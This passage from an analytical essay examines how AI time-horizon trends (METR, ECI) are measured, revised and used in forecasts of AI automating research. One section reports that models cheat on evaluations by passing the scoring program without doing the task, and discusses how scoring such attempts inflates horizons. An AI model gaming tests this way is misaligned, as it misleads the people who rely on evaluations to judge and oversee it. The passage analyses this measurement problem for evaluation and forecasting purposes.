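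In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from these data that the well-known forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times longer. He also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

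These are separate claims about the level of the horizon and about its slope. A constant gap in level only delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at the rate since 2023. A difference in slope would delay distant thresholds by far more.

Part of the difference in level comes from how people measure task length. METR times newcomers to a project, and people who know the project can be ten times faster, as Naam points out. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, this could account for more than three of the five doublings. Another part comes from comparing real work with a horizon extrapolated beyond anything METR has measured. The 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, only 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, though this probably understates the gap because OpenAI's agents in October should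 have been better than a model from early 2026.

The four success rates allow a rough check of the slope. The table shows METR's success curve fitted through each month's two rates, with tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of their range (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
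| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the time horizon on real work has grown at almost the same rate as METR's since-2023 trend, which doubles every 4.3 months. At 80% success, it has grown very slowly, as Naam claims. The rates differ because success now falls off more gradually with task length than it did in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists similar differences between broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. Kinds of work that lag this far behind can hold down the 80% horizon while the average keeps improving.

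The slow growth of the 80% horizon is much less certain than the faster growth of the 50% horizon. Agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of a few minutes, much shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks used here. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time less than 8 months, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

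OpenAI warns that the rates also depend on which tasks researchers hand over, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The rates overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to avoid the agents' weak spots, and understate it if researchers have become more ambitious. OpenAI's September report gives some support to the second possibility, because it found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level work over time.

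Other evidence counts against a general slowdown. The same Russian article reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, more than Epoch's estimate of 14 for the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that progress is accelerating, but that this is visible only when the companies' unreleased models are included. Both points concern capability scores, however, and Naam objects that scores can keep rising without an equal improvement in real work.

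Naam's case is therefore strong on the trend's level but unproven on its slope. How much the slope matters depends on how reliably AI must perform for the event to happen. An 80% horizon on real work that starts at 16 minutes must double 9.3 times to reach a working month. It would get there in 2030 if it doubled every 5 months, and in 2041 if it doubled every 19 months.

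## When the test changes or runs out of hard tasks

A trend can steepen or flatten even when no model has changed, because the people who run the test add tasks, correct mistakes, change the scoring or fit a different curve. METR made all of these changes to its series in 2026.

### New tasks in January

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and some were easy to pass by exploiting the scoring program. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new version were kept unaltered from the old one. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but found that the switch explained little of the change in scores.

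With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mostly because an older model scored lower. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 9 minutes on the old tasks and about 5 on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose only from 289 minutes to 320. Between these two models, the doubling time drops from 113 days to 93, and GPT-4o's lower score accounts for over four-fifths of the extra growth, measured in doublings.

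*METR time horizons now 10x year* treated the release as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024. The confirmation is weak because many of the models and tasks were the same as before. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean the new series measures a slightly different quantity.

### A corrected fit in March

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program finds the horizon and slope $\beta$ that make a model's results most probable, but the old version also applied a penalty that grew with $\beta^2$, a technique called regularisation, which made every success curve too shallow.

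Suppose the results clearly show that a strong model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then $4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 10.1 hours if the slope $\beta$ is 0.60 and 12.4 hours if $\beta$ is 0.55. A slightly shallower curve therefore lengthens a strong model's horizon, but it shortens a weak model's because the weak model's 50% point lies among the easiest tasks. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert reports that Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

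A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023. The correction also flattens the trend slightly because it changed the older models' results less.

Even with the corrected fit, better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply at long task lengths. At the edge of the task set, the estimate therefore depends partly on tasks unrelated to long projects.

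### Why intervals widen when hard tasks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that it can no longer distinguish between them. As Ho and colleagues explain, a very good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%, so a benchmark can compare models only while their scores are in the middle.

A time horizon estimate gradually loses precision as the test runs out of hard tasks. In METR's formula, an attempt at a task that the model completes with probability $p$ provides information about the horizon in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, less than 0.05 when $p$ is 95%, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Once a model passes nearly every task, hundreds more attempts would barely narrow the interval around the estimate.

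Repeating the same tasks helps even less than this suggests, because a model tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

A shortage of long tasks widens the upper end of the interval most, since only failures on such tasks can rule out a longer horizon. The January release raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. In February, the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its estimate. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, but Lee warned that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

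When a test has few hard tasks left, the result can depend on a handful of them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, METR's research engineering tasks, and the test set includes only five of those. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

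The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. For some tasks, METR had only an estimate of how long a human would take, and it found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because of these errors, the lengths of the tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowers recent models' time horizons by 10 to 15%.

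For Claude Mythos Preview METR gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". A forecaster who plots this as exactly 16 pulls down the end of the line, where a single point has the most influence on the slope. Leaving the model out throws away the evidence that it did very well. Statisticians treat such a result as a censored observation, meaning one known only to lie beyond some limit. If the trend gives $\hat y$ for the release date, in doublings above one hour, and results scatter around it by $\sigma$, the model contributes to the fit the probability of landing above the limit:

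$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat y-\log_2 16}{\sigma}\right)$$

This penalises a line that passes well below 16 hours on that date and hardly distinguishes between lines that pass well above it.

The obvious remedy is to build longer tasks, but these are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the cost of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 at around \$100,000. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 100 hours would require 6,000 hours, more than twice the human time spent on METR's entire original study. In early 2026, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could make similar new software tasks fast enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year. Agents had already attempted well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

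### Scoring attempts that cheat

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Cheating here means passing the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

Suppose a model attempts a long task eight times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 80% if the evaluator discards them, and 88% if they count as successes. On a saturated task set, the success curve turns such gaps into very large differences in the horizon. An increase in the horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR did not consider these horizon figures robust.

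Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how often a model will do the work it was given, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have succeeded as often on those as on the others. That probably overstates the model's ability, because cheating helps a model more on a task it can't otherwise finish.

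For a trend, scoring cheating consistently matters as much as which scoring rule is used. If newer models cheat more often, a series that counts cheating as success will rise faster than one that counts it as failure. Metavert puts the share of illegitimate successes on tasks longer than eight hours at 16% or more, so the problem isn't confined to one model's release. A forecaster should at least check that every model in the fit was scored by the same rule.

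### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published new results for public models. They reported a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months), between January's estimates of 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 131 days for the trend since 2023. The tasks also changed, so the increase from 89 to 110 days doesn't mean that progress has slowed.

The human times for the much longer tasks that METR added are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Errors in them could change the slope of the trend, because long tasks affect the scores of recent models much more than those of old ones. If the estimates were double the true times and inflated only the newest horizons, two years of growth measured at 110 days per doubling would include one doubling too many, and the true doubling time would be about 129 days.

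Kinniment and colleagues ran their own robustness checks. Nine days later, ErnestScribbler published an independent check that barely changed the estimated doubling time. In that check, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

The update also tested models on work that needs judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

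A forecaster can't extend a trend from a task that every model fails. Like a saturated benchmark, such a task doesn't distinguish between models, because one that almost produced a useful design gets the same zero as one that came nowhere near. These failures do show that the 110-day doubling time describes tasks with checkable answers, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how fast models' judgment is improving or when models will catch up.

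### When equal multiples are not equal steps

Even a fixed set of tasks and scores can give different horizons under a different statistical model. The flexible curve that Fithian put in place of METR's straight line in October 2026 is a spline, which is made of smoothly joined pieces:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI $j$ completes a task that takes humans time $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability, and $f$ converts that time into difficulty. All the AIs share the same $f$ and slope. A fuller version uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to let individual tasks and families of related tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests.

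Because this curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always mean the same increase in ability. To test the two versions, Fithian and Nguyen split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the new curve changes the shape of the past trend more than its current level.

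The paper finds that METR's published horizons follow the ability scores $\alpha_j$ almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.996), more closely than they follow the paper's own improved time horizons. METR's straight line may therefore be a trend in a general ability score, expressed in hours. The ability trend could continue unchanged even if the conversion into hours stopped working.

This matters for any extrapolation past the longest tasks. Fithian sees no reason in advance to expect the roughly straight relation to hold for longer tasks. In the working-month example, Opus 4.5 is 4.97 doublings short of 167 hours, and half of that distance lies beyond 30 hours, where the January task set ended. If ability keeps rising at a constant rate but each doubling beyond 30 hours needs 1.5 times as much ability as the earlier ones, the crossing date moves from early September 2027 to mid-February 2028. If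 each needs half as much as the earlier ones, it moves to late March 2027.

Gregory Lewis makes a broader objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so they can't show whether capabilities are accelerating. He is right that a change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, so a steeper line doesn't prove that AI is gaining ability faster. The objection matters less when the threshold is a score on the same test, because a forecaster then needs only a regular series, and the right curve gives the same crossing date on any scale.

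### Linking an old test to a new one

To continue a series after the test changes, testers need to run some models on both versions. The differences between each model's two scores show how to convert old values into new ones. In educational testing this is called linking.

The simplest link assumes that the new version shifts every score by the same number of doublings. If $k$ models have scores on both versions and their shifts vary with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average shift is $s/\sqrt{k}$. METR lists both scores for seven models in its table of changes. Their shifts average almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings, which gives a standard error of 0.25. With three shared models, the standard error would be 0.38 doublings, or seven weeks of progress at the rate since 2023.

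But a constant shift fits these seven models poorly. The five models from 2025 all went up, by 0.3 doublings on average, while the two versions of GPT-4 went down by about 0.9. The link therefore needs a slope as well as a shift, and the slope depends on the two GPT-4 versions, which are old and closely related.

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new test, because that would have required major changes to the scaffold. It used their old values alongside the other models' new ones without adjustment. If all three values had fallen as much as GPT-4's did, the doubling time since 2019 would be roughly 183 days instead of 196. They might not have fallen, since the weakest models' scores depend on very short tasks and the 73 new tasks came from a collection of longer ones.

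Running more models on both versions of the test would help testers convert scores only if both versions can measure those models. A model that passes every old task or fails every new one is of little use for the conversion. Companies also withdraw old models. METR measured an early GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks before they became unavailable, but had to use its old software.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

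The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to a chain of benchmarks. In this small example, each score is calculated with the index's formula, $\sigma(\alpha(C-D))$, with slope $\alpha = 1$ for both benchmarks.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2% |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | 98% | 50% |

The easy benchmark separates A from B well, and the rise from 50% to 88% between them corresponds to two units of capability. The hard benchmark puts C two units above B, so C is four units above A. The fit could give the same result even if A had never taken the hard benchmark and C had never taken the easy one, and the two extreme scores in the table would then be predictions.

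In this case, only B links the two benchmarks. If its developer had trained it on questions like those in the easy benchmark, the estimates of both B's and C's capability would be too high. The gap between B and C also depends on the hard benchmark's slope. If that slope were 0.8 instead of 1, the gap would be 2.5 units. With many models and overlapping benchmarks, Ho and colleagues can estimate slopes and difficulties together, and one unusual model distorts the results less.

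The index can therefore outlast any single benchmark, provided that new, harder ones are added before the old ones saturate and enough models are tested on both. Its unit is arbitrary, however. Fithian points out that the time horizon is easier to interpret but can't combine so many kinds of test. Adding a benchmark to the ECI also requires refitting the whole index, which can change the scores of models that Epoch did not retest, so a score from one edition shouldn't go into a trend fitted to another.

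### What to recalculate after a revision

The January release shows how to separate the effect of a revision from new evidence about AI progress. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which puts a working-month horizon in mid-March 2028. The new values put it in early September 2027. Nearly all of the change comes from the revised slope described earlier, and the higher starting value accounts for 24 days of it. A forecaster should first make this comparison on the same list of models, then add any released since.

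The scatter around the trend also needs recalculating, because it sets the width of the prediction interval. After the January revision, METR's combined series since 2019 fitted a straight line slightly less well. Old residuals no longer apply either. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, so comparing the new figure with the old line would put it 0.6 doublings further ahead of the trend, though the model had not changed.

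When the test is revised, the threshold may have to change too. A threshold of one working month stays at 167 hours, but thresholds for events are often based on a judgment about what current models can do. Suppose someone decided in 2025 that replacing a programmer would take a horizon 1,000 times as long as GPT-5's, or 2,300 hours. On the revised scale, the same judgment gives almost 3,600 hours, and keeping the old number would make the forecast date nearly three months too early.

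## Updating on a single new model result

METR's corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was about 12 hours, more than twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 73 days earlier. After Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. They had other reasons too, since the error in a single horizon estimate is large enough that it justifies only a small revision.

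### Fixing the band before the result

Before the model is tested, the forecaster writes down the trend, the starting value and a prediction interval for the model's score on its release date. A forecaster who waits until the score is known can choose a trend that makes it look either ordinary or surprising.

For Opus 4.6, the starting value is 320 minutes and the since-2023 doubling time is 131 days, so the trend predicts 471 minutes. The error has four parts, all in doublings. The starting value has an error of 0.54. In January a forecaster could only guess that the new measurement would have an error of about the same size. Models scatter around the line by 0.4, as in the earlier example. An error of 0.4 doublings a year in the slope contributes only 0.08 over 73 days. The combined error is

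$$\sqrt{0.54^2+0.54^2+0.4^2+0.08^2}\approx 0.87$$

which gives a 95% band from 2.4 to 25 hours. METR's first estimate on 20 February was 14.5 hours, and its corrected one was 719 minutes. Both fall well inside the band.

The residual is $\log_2(719/471)$, or 0.61 doublings. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a measurement error of about 0.93 doublings, compared with the guessed 0.54. The forecaster should use the larger figure, because the width of the interval is part of the result, but should leave the trend and the scatter unchanged. The combined error rises to 1.15 doublings, so the residual is about half a standard error, which is unremarkable.

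The choice of starting model hardly matters here. Starting from GPT-5.2, the previous leader in Lee's comparison, the same trend predicts about 8 hours.

### Sharing out the surprise

A score above the line can mean that the measurement was too high, that this model is a one-off jump, or that the trend is steeper than the forecaster thought. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best estimate gives each source a share of the residual in proportion to its variance:

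$$\text{share}_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2}$$

For Opus 4.6, about 65% of the residual is attributed to error in the new measurement and 22% to error in the starting value, meaning that METR had probably underestimated Opus 4.5. Another 12% is attributed to the model itself, and less than 1% to the slope. The slope's share is small because a steeper trend and a flatter one differ little over two and a half months.

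The table shows what each reading implies for a working-month horizon. It also gives the horizon each reading predicts for early September 2026, so later results can help decide between the readings.

| Reading of the residual | Horizon on release | Doubling time | Early September 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measurement noise | 471 minutes | 131 days | 24 hours | early September 2027 |
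| All a lasting one-off jump | 719 minutes | 131 days | 36 hours | mid-June 2027 |
| All a faster slope | 719 minutes | 62 days | 123 hours | start of October 2026 |
| Shared out by variance | about 540 minutes | 130 days | 28 hours | early August 2027 |

Treating the whole residual as a faster slope brings the forecast date forward by 11 months, compared with one month if the residual is split between a faster slope and other explanations. The one-month figure assumes that any jump lasts. If the next model lost the advantage, the date would move about a week later.

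OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means roughly 40 hours, the 62-day doubling time was far too short. Forty hours is close to the forecast that assumes a one-off jump, and fairly close to the 49 hours that METR's since-2024 slope gives without one. The report is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks by then, so it can't show whether there was a jump.

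### How far one figure favours a faster slope

A forecaster may have two definite slopes in mind, such as METR's doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the result is under one of them than under the other. With normal errors of size $\sigma$, and residuals $r_s$ from the slower slope and $r_f$ from the faster one, it is

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{r_s^2-r_f^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

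The faster slope predicts 566 minutes for Opus 4.6, so $r_f$ is 0.34 doublings, while $r_s$ is 0.61. With $\sigma$ at 0.93, the Bayes factor is about 1.2 in favour of the faster slope. Someone who thought the two slopes equally likely should now give the faster one a probability of 54%. In the mixture of three trends described earlier, the result shifts the weights from 25%, 50% and 25% to 29%, 50% and 21%. The new weights alone bring the median forward by about three weeks.

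The two slopes' predictions differ by only 0.27 doublings after 73 days, so almost no score could have strongly favored one over the other. A Bayes factor of 10 would have required a horizon of about 1,500 hours, and a forecaster who saw that would have rejected both slopes.

The calculation makes three assumptions, and none of them changes the answer much.

- It assumes that both horizons are on one scale. The 320 minutes predates METR's March correction and the 719 minutes follows it. Lowering the starting value by 20%, the most that the correction took off any recent model, raises the Bayes factor to 1.3.
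- It assumes normal errors, but METR's interval stretches much further up than down. Using only the lower half of the interval, which is the relevant half if the true value was on trend, gives 1.4.
- It assumes that the starting value is exact. Including its error and the scatter between models lowers the Bayes factor to 1.1.

The choice of tasks matters more, since it can reverse the direction of the evidence. When METR excluded its public tasks, it found 7 hours 11 minutes, which is less than either slope predicts. With the same starting value, that result would slightly favour the slower slope.

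In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This suggests that people will overreact to a new model result with a Bayes factor of 1.2, which is a weak signal but looks strong when plotted well above the trend line on a famous chart.

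### A second high result

If two results have independent errors, their Bayes factors multiply, but results from the same test are not fully independent. METR runs every model on the same tasks, so if a few long tasks happen to suit the current generation of models, several scores in a row will be too high for the same reason.

Suppose another model had come out 73 days after Opus 4.6. The since-2023 trend predicts 11.6 hours for that date. The table gives the combined Bayes factor for both results, first with independent errors and then with an illustrative error correlation of 0.7. Both calculations again treat the starting value as exact.

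| Second model's horizon | Distance above the slower trend | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7 hours | 0.61 doublings, the same as before | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 27 hours | 1.22 doublings, twice as much | 2.1 | 1.9 |

If the second model lands the same distance above the line as the first and their errors are correlated, it adds almost no evidence. A shared error can explain a constant gap but not a growing one, so the bottom row stays near 2 even with correlated errors. A value near 2 is still modest evidence, and showing that the slope has permanently changed takes tests on many results.

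### Cotra's revision

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours, and her 80th percentile about 40 hours. In early March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. If her January distribution was roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the probability it assigned to a figure over 100 hours was about 1%.

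The 12-hour figure alone doesn't justify raising the forecast to 100 hours. Cotra's January median implied growth from 5 hours to 24 over 13 months. If she had accepted the 12-hour figure in full and kept that growth rate, her new median would have been about 43 hours. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 by the end of December requires horizons to double about every three and a half months, the pace she gives for 2025.

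She could have used that pace in January but mostly relied on a remembered rule of two doublings a year. She also notes in her footnotes that she had dated the 5 hours to the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November. Correcting both gives about 68 hours for the end of 2026 without any data from that year. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost three-quarters of the way from 24 hours to 100. Most of the revision could therefore have come from a better reading of the old evidence, which Opus 4.6 prompted her to revisit.

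She had new evidence besides the headline number. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in about six attempts, and four every time. These results are more direct evidence than the fitted horizon because they don't depend on the shape of the success curve, although METR had only estimated the lengths of most of those tasks. She also pointed to a C compiler that AI agents had written and a large game they had ported. Those projects were very precisely specified, and she thought horizons on such work already exceeded 100 hours.

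Her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 hardly changed. In January she had put it at 10%, which other forecasters told her was rather high, and in March 10% again seemed about right to her. She defined full automation as the point at which firing all the technical staff would slow progress by only a quarter. An AI with a 100-hour time horizon may still lack the research judgement needed for that.

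### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised his forecast twice in under a year, in opposite directions. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August, after GPT-5's release, he cut this to about 15%, which is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 1.9 against full automation by that date.

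GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short of the 8 hours he had thought plausible by then. Horizons had grown faster in 2025 than before, but the data were also consistent with a one-off jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by ordinary progress. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. Reaching an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028 would require an average doubling time of 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance.

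His probability for the start of 2033 fell much less, from 50% to 45%. Steady growth at or above the old trend made a very fast breakthrough less likely, but it also made an early plateau less likely, which partly offset the drop for 2033. A low result can narrow a forecast by making both extremes less likely.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model. OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, in which case GPT-5 was weak evidence about the best model anyone could build. Greenblatt's argument rested partly on the whole year's results, but the objection has some merit. METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5 also reduces the shortfall to 1.2 doublings.

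In spring 2026 he revised his forecast in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at somewhat below 30%, perhaps 26%, up from about 15%, which is equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 2 in favour. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, but he did not update much on them because some models should land well above the trend line. He made the larger update when Opus 4.6 and probably the next Codex models beat his expectations again.

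Much of his other evidence came from his own work with AI agents. He had built software to coordinate them and given them two very large programming projects, on which they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. He now thought the 50% horizon on large tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, where he had expected a factor of 4. His evidence against shorter timelines included the agents' judgement, which was still poor and was improving more slowly than their other abilities. He warned that his numbers were unstable, and he had moved back towards longer timelines within the previous week just by thinking more.

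Cotra and Greenblatt both relied on Opus 4.6 and the same C compiler, so treating their revisions as independent evidence counts those results twice.

A forecast revision can also combine new model results with a change in how models are measured. In its spring update, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its reasons included the switch to METR's January task set and results from newly measured models, such as Opus 4.6. In the working-month example, the January revision of the task set moves the date by about six months, and the shared-out Opus 4.6 result moves it by one month. If a forecaster states the two effects separately, readers can see how much of the change comes from new model results.

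### Why forecasters shouldn't expect to revise in a known direction

A forecaster who expects the next few models to raise their probability should raise it now. For any event, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster expects to hold after the next result, weighted by how likely each result is:

$$p_{\text{now}}=\sum_i \Pr(\text{result}_i)\;p_{\text{after result}_i}$$

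Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a working-month horizon by September 2027 at 50%. If a high result has a 25% chance and would raise the forecast to 62%, then any other result has to lower it to 46%. A forecaster who plans to raise the forecast after a high result and leave it unchanged otherwise is breaking the rule.

The rule applies to probabilities and to average dates, but forecasters usually publish medians, which can drift in a predictable direction. For example, a forecast that gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2028 and a 40% chance of arrival in 2040 has a median of 2028. If the forecaster will soon learn which date is right, the median will either stay at 2028 or move to 2040, so on average it will move almost five years later. The same effect is milder in forecasts with a long tail of late dates. Several moves of a median in the same direction are therefore not enough to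 show that the forecaster is biased.

Uncertainty should shrink on average as results come in, but it can grow in a particular case. AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, in expectation, reduce the uncertainty about an automated coder, or else the forecasters were making a mistake. But if progress were slower than expected, the forecast might become less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

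### A test for changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test that works even when nobody knows what the right forecast was. They measure how much a forecaster's probability $\pi$ moves by adding up the squared changes, and measure uncertainty as $\pi(1-\pi)$:

$$\text{movement}=\sum_t(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2,\qquad \text{uncertainty reduction}=\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_T(1-\pi_T)$$

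For someone who updates correctly, the two are equal on average. Large changes of mind should come with a matching gain in certainty.

In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts the probability that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

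Greenblatt's three probabilities, 25%, 15% and about 26%, give a movement of 0.022, while his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. But someone who starts at 25% should expect a total movement of 0.188 by the time the question is settled. His movement so far is about an eighth of that, so these two revisions are not a sign of overreaction.

One forecaster's record can prove overreaction only if the forecast moves a great deal. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and for someone who starts at 50% it should total 0.25 on average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a correct updater would exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who swings between 40% and 60% with every release adds 0.04 each time, so it would take about 33 swings to pass even 1.31. No such limit exists for very small movements,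 so the test can't show that a single forecaster updates too little.

The test also doesn't work on forecasts stated as dates. A probability lies between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging whether a change is large, but a date has no such limits. Without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, nobody can tell whether a shift of 18 months was too much. Forecasters who want others to check their updating should publish probabilities that the threshold will be reached by fixed dates.

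Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical questions and found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Overreacting to new information produces excess movement, and so does forgetting how much earlier evidence should still count.

A forecaster can still revise often. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters in a geopolitical tournament made frequent, small updates. This is a correlation, and the habit may result from skill or from following the news closely. The finding is consistent with the Opus 4.6 calculation, in which a striking result justified moving the date by about a month.

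### Low results

The same calculation applies to a score below the trend line, but a low score from one model is weaker evidence about the frontier than a high one. The company may have chosen to release a smaller, cheaper model than the best it could build, and a competitor's model may still hold the record.

A new result also has to be compared with the forecast for the same date. According to tdo, METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. One commenter called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027, which showed 4 hours at the end of 2025. That date was still more than four months away, so his argument depended on a guess that no bigger release would come that year. He needed to measure the residual from the curve's value in August.

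A low result on one indicator may be weak evidence about another. Naam points to the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon on its researchers' real tasks. That should push back a forecast of when AI will do such work reliably, but it should have much less effect on a forecast of when METR's 50% horizon will reach 167 hours, because the gap between the two measures may be widening.

### Months without a record

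A chart of record-setting models changes only when a model sets a new record. A forecaster who updates only then will always revise upwards, which breaks the rule against predictable revisions. If a new record would raise the forecast, each month without one has to lower it a little.

A simple model treats records as arriving at random, with $m$ months between them on average. The probability of no record in $k$ months is then $e^{-k/m}$. Suppose records come every 3 months if the trend continues and every 6 months if it has slowed. The Bayes factor in favour of a slowdown after $k$ quiet months is

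$$\frac{e^{-k/6}}{e^{-k/3}}=e^{k/6}$$

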